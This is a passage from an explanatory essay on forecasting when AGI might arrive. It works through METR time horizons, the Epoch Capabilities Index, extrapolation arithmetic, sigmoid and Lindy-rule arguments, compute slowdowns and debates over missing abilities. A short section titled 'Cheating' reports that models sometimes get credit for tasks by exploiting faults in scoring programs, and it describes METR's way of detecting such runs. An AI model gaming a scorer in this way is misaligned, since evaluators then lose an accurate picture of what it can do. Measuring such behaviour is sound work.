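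MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a much more dramatic conclusion by comparing growth rates. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and infer that total research effort will grow enormously faster once AI's contribution rivals ours. They count better algorithms and more compute as additional AI labour, but make no similar adjustment for the better tools that human researchers get. They also say that much of AI's growth comes from spending and algorithms that need continued research. A slowdown in one of these could therefore slow the others.

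METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within the next twelve months. 凤凰网 reports that, largely because of METR's work, the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. METR is less sure of its own finding, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outside forecasters have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it.

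## What capability measures record and how they are projected forward

Forecasters outside the AI companies see little of the internal evidence, but they can test released models. The result they most often use to forecast dates is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes how people use the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

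### How METR gets a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and other METR researchers, introduced the time horizon. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026).

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. A program scores every attempt, so METR can only use tasks whose results software can check.

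METR measures human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, usually about four per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure instead. The professionals get the same instructions as the AI and don't already know the project. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

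Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time and *p* is the model's chance of success, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. METR chooses α and β separately for each model. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

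At 50% success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at no less than 16 hours for 50% success and at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. If we treat the first as exactly 16 hours, the two are 2.4 doublings apart and β is about 0.59. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the model's odds of success by about 44%. On this curve, Mythos has an 85% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 36% chance at 32 hours and less than 2% at 2,000 hours, though 2,000 hours is far longer than any task METR has tested.

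A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Letting a model try again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

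(The horizon is also not the longest task that a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way before outlining the method correctly.)

### The series up to Mythos

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
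| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January figures. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models are probably a little high.

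METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates. Its January analysis gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161) if the line starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. METR published no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on less than two years of models.

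The figures also depend on the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall, but thinks their spread of difficulty is probably slightly different.

Even a forecast for the end of the same year depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. If she had used the 89-day doubling time and counted from the release of Opus 4.5, she would have forecast more than 100 hours. Within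 weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the main alternative to METR's measure, doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who have taken different exams. If enough students have taken more than one exam, the results show both how able each student is and how hard each exam is. Epoch applies the same method to models and benchmarks, so it can compare a new model with one from 2023 even if they have few benchmarks in common, and it can add a harder benchmark when models master the old ones.

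On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that covering many benchmarks leaves the index without an interpretable unit. People understand an hour of human work without knowing the test, but nobody knows which index score would amount to AGI, or whether a one-point gain at 160 represents the same improvement as one at 130.

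A forecaster can convert index points into task lengths. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. This agrees with METR's recent trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the five-point rule comes from the same models whose horizons METR measured.

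The conversion is more useful for models with no reliable METR measurement. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most capable models available can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes the five-point rule still holds above the range where anyone could check it.

The recent data points may reflect progress in particular fields more than general capability. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three capability metrics, all focused on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning therefore works well. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, although the data for that test covered only about a year before companies introduced reasoning models.

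### Turning the trend into a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take 20 months at METR's 89-day doubling time, 28 months at four months per doubling and 49 months at seven months per doubling. A forecaster counting from spring 2026 therefore gets a date around the end of 2027, in the second half of 2028 or in spring 2030, respectively.

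The table below changes one choice at a time and gives the wait in months.

| Starting value and target | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to 2,000 hours | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Start at 8.5 hours | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| Start at 55 hours | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Target of one working month (167 hours) | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Target of ten working years (20,000 hours) | 30 | 41 | 72 |
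| 80% success, starting at 3.1 hours | 27 | 37 | 65 |

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time and the target. Going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest adds 29 months to the central case. Raising the target from a month to ten years adds 27 months, at four months per doubling. METR's interval for Mythos is very wide, but starting from one end instead of the other moves the date by only 11 months. The wait varies with the logarithm of the starting value and of the target, so a tenfold error in either changes it by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate.

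METR's data give no reason to choose a task horizon of a year over one of a month as the target for AGI. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Much of an employee's work in a year consists of shorter tasks, and a one-month horizon might be enough for most of it. But building up a line of research can take many years, so a forecaster who thinks AGI must be able to do that on its own has to choose a much longer horizon.

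Requiring higher reliability also pushes the forecast later. If we extend the Mythos curve to 99% success, the horizon is about four minutes, nearly eight doublings below the 50% figure. Requiring 99% success on year-long tasks would therefore add about 31 months to the central estimate of 28. However, the curve is least trustworthy at this end. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

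All of these dates are for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves were very different, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon for some ability that AGI needs is a hundredth of the one for software but grows equally fast, it will reach the same target 6.6 doublings later, which is more than two years at the four-month rate.

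### Too few long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, its horizon depends on a handful of tasks whose lengths are partly guesswork, which is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than five times its estimated horizon.

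Longer tasks are slow to produce. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist. METR would have to employ someone for a year to time a single task at the 2,000-hour target, and a better model might well come out before the person finished.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, which researchers call saturation. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test can't measure further improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved.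 The two scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch had cut the set from 50 problems to 43 while correcting errors. Even if models became far more capable, their scores on this test could barely rise, and a forecaster looking only at those scores would see progress stop.

### Cheating

Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches its runs for signs of this, and people then review the suspicious ones. If the model cheated, METR could count the run as a failure, because the model didn't do the task, or exclude it, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating.

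In June 2026 METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. For a model with a success curve as steep as Mythos's, raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 60% would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long. That would move a projected date by less than three months at the four-month doubling rate, but it could easily reverse the order of two models.

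### Time and difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks, using results from 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in METR's formula with a function of log₂ *t* that could rise at different speeds in different places, and fitted its shape to the data.

The function rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take a person. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success better than METR's did on tasks held back from the fitting.

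The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. The new estimates for some of the six models that METR put between 2 and 15 minutes fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction hardly changes a projection that starts from 16 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on human times. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). So METR's figures still measure how good models are at this set of tasks, even where the minutes are wrong if taken literally.

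### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, all the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

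The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts METR's line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. But the slope would be too shallow if METR's more skilled contractors tended to get the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Horizons would then have been growing faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

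### Horizons on company work

OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates on real internal tasks. From these, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons he gets from converting index scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

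Some of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project. Naam reports that an expert in the area might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a full factor of ten at OpenAI, the remaining gap is about threefold, or less than two doublings. The forecaster should then adjust the target too, because a year of work on METR's scale might take an experienced employee only about 200 hours.

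The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run doubling time, but they are the closest available evidence on how fast AI is improving at AI research. The projection also depends more on the growth rate than on the starting value.

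### Beyond the longest tasks

The longest tasks in METR's January set take about 30 hours, less than one doubling above the 16-hour starting point. Six of the seven doublings in the projection to 2,000 hours are therefore beyond the longest task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate in that range. If it flattened out, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in AI could raise the horizon from a week to several months. If it rose more steeply, the horizon might barely move while models continued to improve.

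METR has begun to test this range. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

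Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models have also improved on this kind of task, with METR rating recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

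## How long a capability trend can be expected to last

The projection from 16 hours to a working year assumes that time horizons will double seven more times at a steady rate. Nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic speeds up while most people can still catch the disease and slows down as fewer are left to infect, so the total number of cases follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The AI trend will probably level off too at some point, as people who doubt it often say, but a date for AGI depends on when growth slows and how long time horizons are by then.

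### Why early data can't show the bend

The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, in which a quantity *y* grows at the rate

*k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. The term in brackets slows the growth, but at first it has almost no effect. It equals 0.99 when *y* is 1% of the ceiling and 0.95 when *y* is 5%. To detect the slowdown over that fivefold growth, a forecaster would have to notice that the percentage growth rate had fallen by about 4%. METR's estimates of the doubling time are far too uncertain to reveal a change that small. The curve stops getting steeper at its inflection point, which is half the ceiling, and by then the percentage growth rate has halved.

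Better data don't always make it easier to predict when a trend will end. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe a curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Even perfect measurements from before that point fit every higher ceiling equally well. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives an example of how this might happen. Enthusiasts buy a new technology first, and if more cautious buyers behave differently, early sales can't be used to predict how many people will eventually buy it. AI progress could be similarly hard to predict if the tasks that are easiest to train on have come first.

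According to Sandberg and colleagues, people who fit a sigmoid to a trend typically get an inflection point close to the present and a highly uncertain ceiling. In a simulated epidemic, each later forecast put the inflection point later, until the actual inflection point was reached.

In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) found the same problem when forecasting COVID-19 cases in Spain. They fitted a model to the case numbers up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. The 95% range of its projections included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth, and the model gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing measures. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve. The range was still wide when they gave the model perfect simulated data.

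### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's release. METR had earlier tried a sigmoid and got an inflection point far in the future.

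Their curve fits the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models, because their horizons are the longest. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes, whereas missing GPT-4's horizon by half is an error of less than three. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve on the data they used to fit it. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. A later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* but repeats that disclaimer.

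They also give a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + γ × reasoning ability)

Reasoning ability counts only for models trained to reason step by step before answering, and γ sets how much it matters. Base ability and reasoning ability follow separate logistic curves. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

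A product like this can look exponential for a long time. Suppose two technologies each double a system's ability every year, so that together they quadruple it. If one levels off, ability only doubles each year, and if both do, it stops growing. For ability to keep quadrupling, a new technology has to take off each time an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues therefore think the exponential will last only if there are more breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and they leave others to judge how likely that is.

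Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to 2017, the training methods behind chatbots to 2022 and reasoning to 2024. Going by that list, another breakthrough within a few years would be unsurprising. But the shrinking gaps are weaker evidence that breakthroughs are speeding up than they look, because by 2040 a step from 2024 may seem too minor to list.

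Epoch AI also separated reasoning models from the rest, and found that progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months, which is a stricter test than fitting all the points at once. Overall, the best predictor was a straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. None of the eight was an S-curve, so Epoch didn't test the logistic curve directly. But if time horizons had passed a logistic inflection point in June 2025, their percentage growth rate should have been falling, and Epoch found that it had risen.

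Later models have ruled out the simple logistic curve, whose ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point and had a horizon of about 2.3 hours on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. The bottom of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. That figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)*, which uses a larger set of tasks that raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it raised Mythos's by as much, the bottom of the interval would be 5.5 hours on the old tasks, which is still too high for the curve.

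The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from AI models released in early 2026 couldn't show which projection was right. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has continued on its earlier trend, and METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Both results are evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, though neither comes from the original tasks.

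### Turning points called too early

In May 2026 Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when someone analyses it. The first model to come out after Ge and colleagues' analysis is his leading example. The others are:

- **Birth rates.** In countries where birth rates were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, and it continued at the same pace.
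- **Solar power.** Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook expected installations to level off, and they kept growing.

Sandberg and colleagues also give the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising.

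Alexander picked his examples because they were embarrassing, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also mentions that the airspeed record did stop rising. It rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Still, sigmoid fits tend to put the inflection point near the present, which is a general reason to distrust a curve that has just started to bend.

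### The Lindy rule

If the data can't show when a trend will end, a forecaster might use the trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. Alexander proposes the Lindy rule, the assumption that something of unknown lifespan has a median remaining lifespan equal to its current age.

To derive it, suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction of its life already over, *u*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend's age is *T*, its whole life is *T*/*u*. It will last at least a further *t* if *T*/*u* is at least *T* + *t*, which means that *u* is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since every value of *u* is equally likely, the chance of this is

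*T* / (*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is then 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two is 2/9, or 22%. It has a 1/2 chance of lasting another seven years and a 1/3 chance of lasting another fourteen.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same result differently. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know that chance and start by treating all values up to some maximum as equally likely. Each year the trend survives makes a high value less plausible, so we expect the trend to last longer, even though its actual yearly chance of ending hasn't changed. Laplace reasoned this way about the sunrise, and his rule, applied to seven successful years, gives an 8/10 chance of two more, which is almost the same as 7/9.

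Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The rule gives no finite mean, because calculating one means adding up the chances of surviving each future year, and the sum 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 + … grows without limit. Ord points out that the mean and the median remaining life can't both always equal the age. If the mean always equals the age, the chance of lasting a further *t* is the square of the formula above. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within about three.

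The answer depends just as much on where the trend is taken to begin. The seven-month doubling time goes back to 2019, but the four-month one that produced a date in 2028 describes only the period since 2024. A forecaster in spring 2026 who used it to project 28 months ahead needed a two-year-old trend to last another 2.3 years, and the Lindy rule gives that a 46% chance. For a seven-year-old trend the chance would have been 75%. (A trend can also end by speeding up, as the seven-month one may have done, so a 22% chance of ending isn't a 22% chance of a stall.)

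The most serious objection is that the rule treats the trend as a random draw from trends we know nothing about. If a shop has been open for seven years and its lease runs out in March, nobody should expect it to stay open for another seven. Ord similarly notes that we have so much data on human mortality that a person's survival to a given age teaches us almost nothing new about the risk of dying. Alexander agrees that it is better to understand the causes of a trend where possible, and offers the rule only for people who reject the existing models of AI progress and have no other model.

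One known cause of AI progress is investment in computing hardware, which at its recent growth rate would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. Yet under the Lindy rule, the capability trend has even odds of lasting another seven years. Anyone who accepts those odds has to believe that AI can keep improving at the same pace while investment growth slows.

### Following the causes instead

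Knowing what drives a trend can help forecasters predict where it will level off, even when early data don't show a limit. In the simplest epidemic model, if each infected person would infect three others at the start, the epidemic stops growing once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease. Epidemiologists can calculate this threshold while there are still few cases. Nobody has a formula like this for AI, but forecasters can ask how a slowdown in one of the inputs would affect the trend.

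Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask this about compute. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the idea-production equation, with the compute spent on experiments as the only research effort. Compute therefore contributes twice, by making training runs larger and by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

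future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its computing costs up to 2030, reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder targets are delayed longer because AI still has further to go to reach them when the slowdown starts.

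To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families in which compute varies but the algorithms stay the same. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with ten times the compute giving about 2.8 times the horizon, but the largest models fell slightly below the line. When they allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They don't consider two families decisive evidence, so the size of any delay is very uncertain.

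The assumption that labour never limits progress is more debatable. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more compute. It also does not fit easily with the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024. In the model, this requires faster growth in compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Unless compute for experiments grew much faster than before, something outside the model has contributed to the speed-up.

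The delays also depend on how far AI has advanced when the slowdown begins. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028, and horizon growth with it. The table shows how many months this adds to the projections that start from Mythos's 16-hour horizon in spring 2026.

| Target at 50% success | Delay if horizons had been doubling every 4 months | Delay if they had been doubling every 7 months |
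|---|---|---|
| One working month | none | 3 months |
| One working year | 7 months | 28 months |
| Ten working years | 20 months | 51 months |

At the faster rate, AI reaches the one-month target in 2027, before the slowdown. A forecaster with a target that close can extrapolate without saying much about effort, because much of the computing that developers will use is already under construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. For a target of ten working years, most of the wait comes after 2028 at the slower rate, and nearly half does at the faster rate. The date forecast for that target therefore depends largely on how much companies will invest by then and whether AI researchers can make up for any shortfall.

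## Whether the current direction of research leads to AGI

Investment and automated research can keep a capability trend going, but the trend leads to AGI only if the abilities that are improving are the ones AGI needs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of assuming that they are. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his account of the fallacy as the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum towards human-level intelligence, so any improvement in a program counts as progress, however trivial. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

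### Telling a first step from a false one

A monkey climbing a tree gets slightly closer to the moon, so measuring its height won't show that climbing can't get it there. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose 41 feet, which is lower than many trees, and 43 years later a much bigger rocket took people to the moon. A rocket can go higher with more fuel and more stages, whereas a tree has a top. An engineer could have worked this out in 1926, but nobody understands language models well enough to work out in the same way whether they can lead to AGI.

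Forecasters have to look for indirect signs that research is leading to AGI, such as whether a method's gains carry over to tasks its developers weren't aiming at. Mitchell cites the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3 as systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI. Better chess search turned out mostly to produce better chess programs, while scaling up GPT-3's method produced models that could also write software and solve mathematics problems.

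High test scores can hide a system's failure to generalize to new situations. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several well-known tests of reading and question answering, but Mitchell argued that the tests measured much less than their names suggested. Many of them let systems use shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason and fail when circumstances change. Such tests have poor construct validity, meaning they don't accurately measure the ability they are taken to measure. Scores on these tests may rise steadily because systems are getting better at something AGI doesn't need.

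Language models have since done better than the sceptics expected. Mitchell listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and ChatGPT came out the following year. Models also improved quickly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Dreyfus got specific predictions wrong too. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) mocks his claim that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do. The first-step fallacy is to infer that AGI is near from the fact that AI is improving. These failed predictions don't make that inference valid, but the objection to it doesn't show that AGI is far away either.

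A more worrying sign would be an ability that AGI needs and that stays flat while the others improve.

### What may be missing

Sceptics disagree about how much of today's AI must be replaced to reach AGI. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, while the psychologist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else. Sublime (2025) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI.

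Many researchers share at least the mildest of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. Its best-known result, covered in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AAAI report lists long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory (remembering particular events) and causal reasoning among the missing abilities.

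According to Teun van der Weij, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). AAAI warns that this group selected itself. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% is about 110 people. Respondents also answered before GPT-5 came out.

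TechSpot describes scaling as adding computing power and data, but AI companies also improve their algorithms. Doubting that scaling alone will produce AGI is therefore consistent with expecting AGI soon.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds roughly this view. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April he named three unsolved problems:

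- **Continual learning.** A model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new, so it can't learn a job the way a new employee does.
- **Memory.** Models lose track of important details over long conversations and tasks.
- **Consistent reasoning.** A model that solves difficult mathematics problems can still make elementary logical mistakes.

The first two closely match items on AAAI's list, yet Hassabis expects AGI within a few years. People who agree about what is missing can evidently still disagree about how long it will take to develop.

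AAAI's chapter on embodied AI gives a reason more of the same training might not help. Writers leave out the mundane knowledge they assume their readers share, and watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. The chapter concludes that this kind of common sense can only come from interaction with the world. Dreyfus also thought common sense was the obstacle researchers kept failing to anticipate. The chapter's argument is a stronger objection to models that learn only from text than to AI agents that learn by trial and error on a computer. The chapter itself says that a body is sufficient for learning about cause and effect, but not strictly necessary.

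### Scoring each ability separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, proposes a way to see which abilities are lagging. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. A standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical and sensory ones and give each of the other ten a weight of 10%.

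| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
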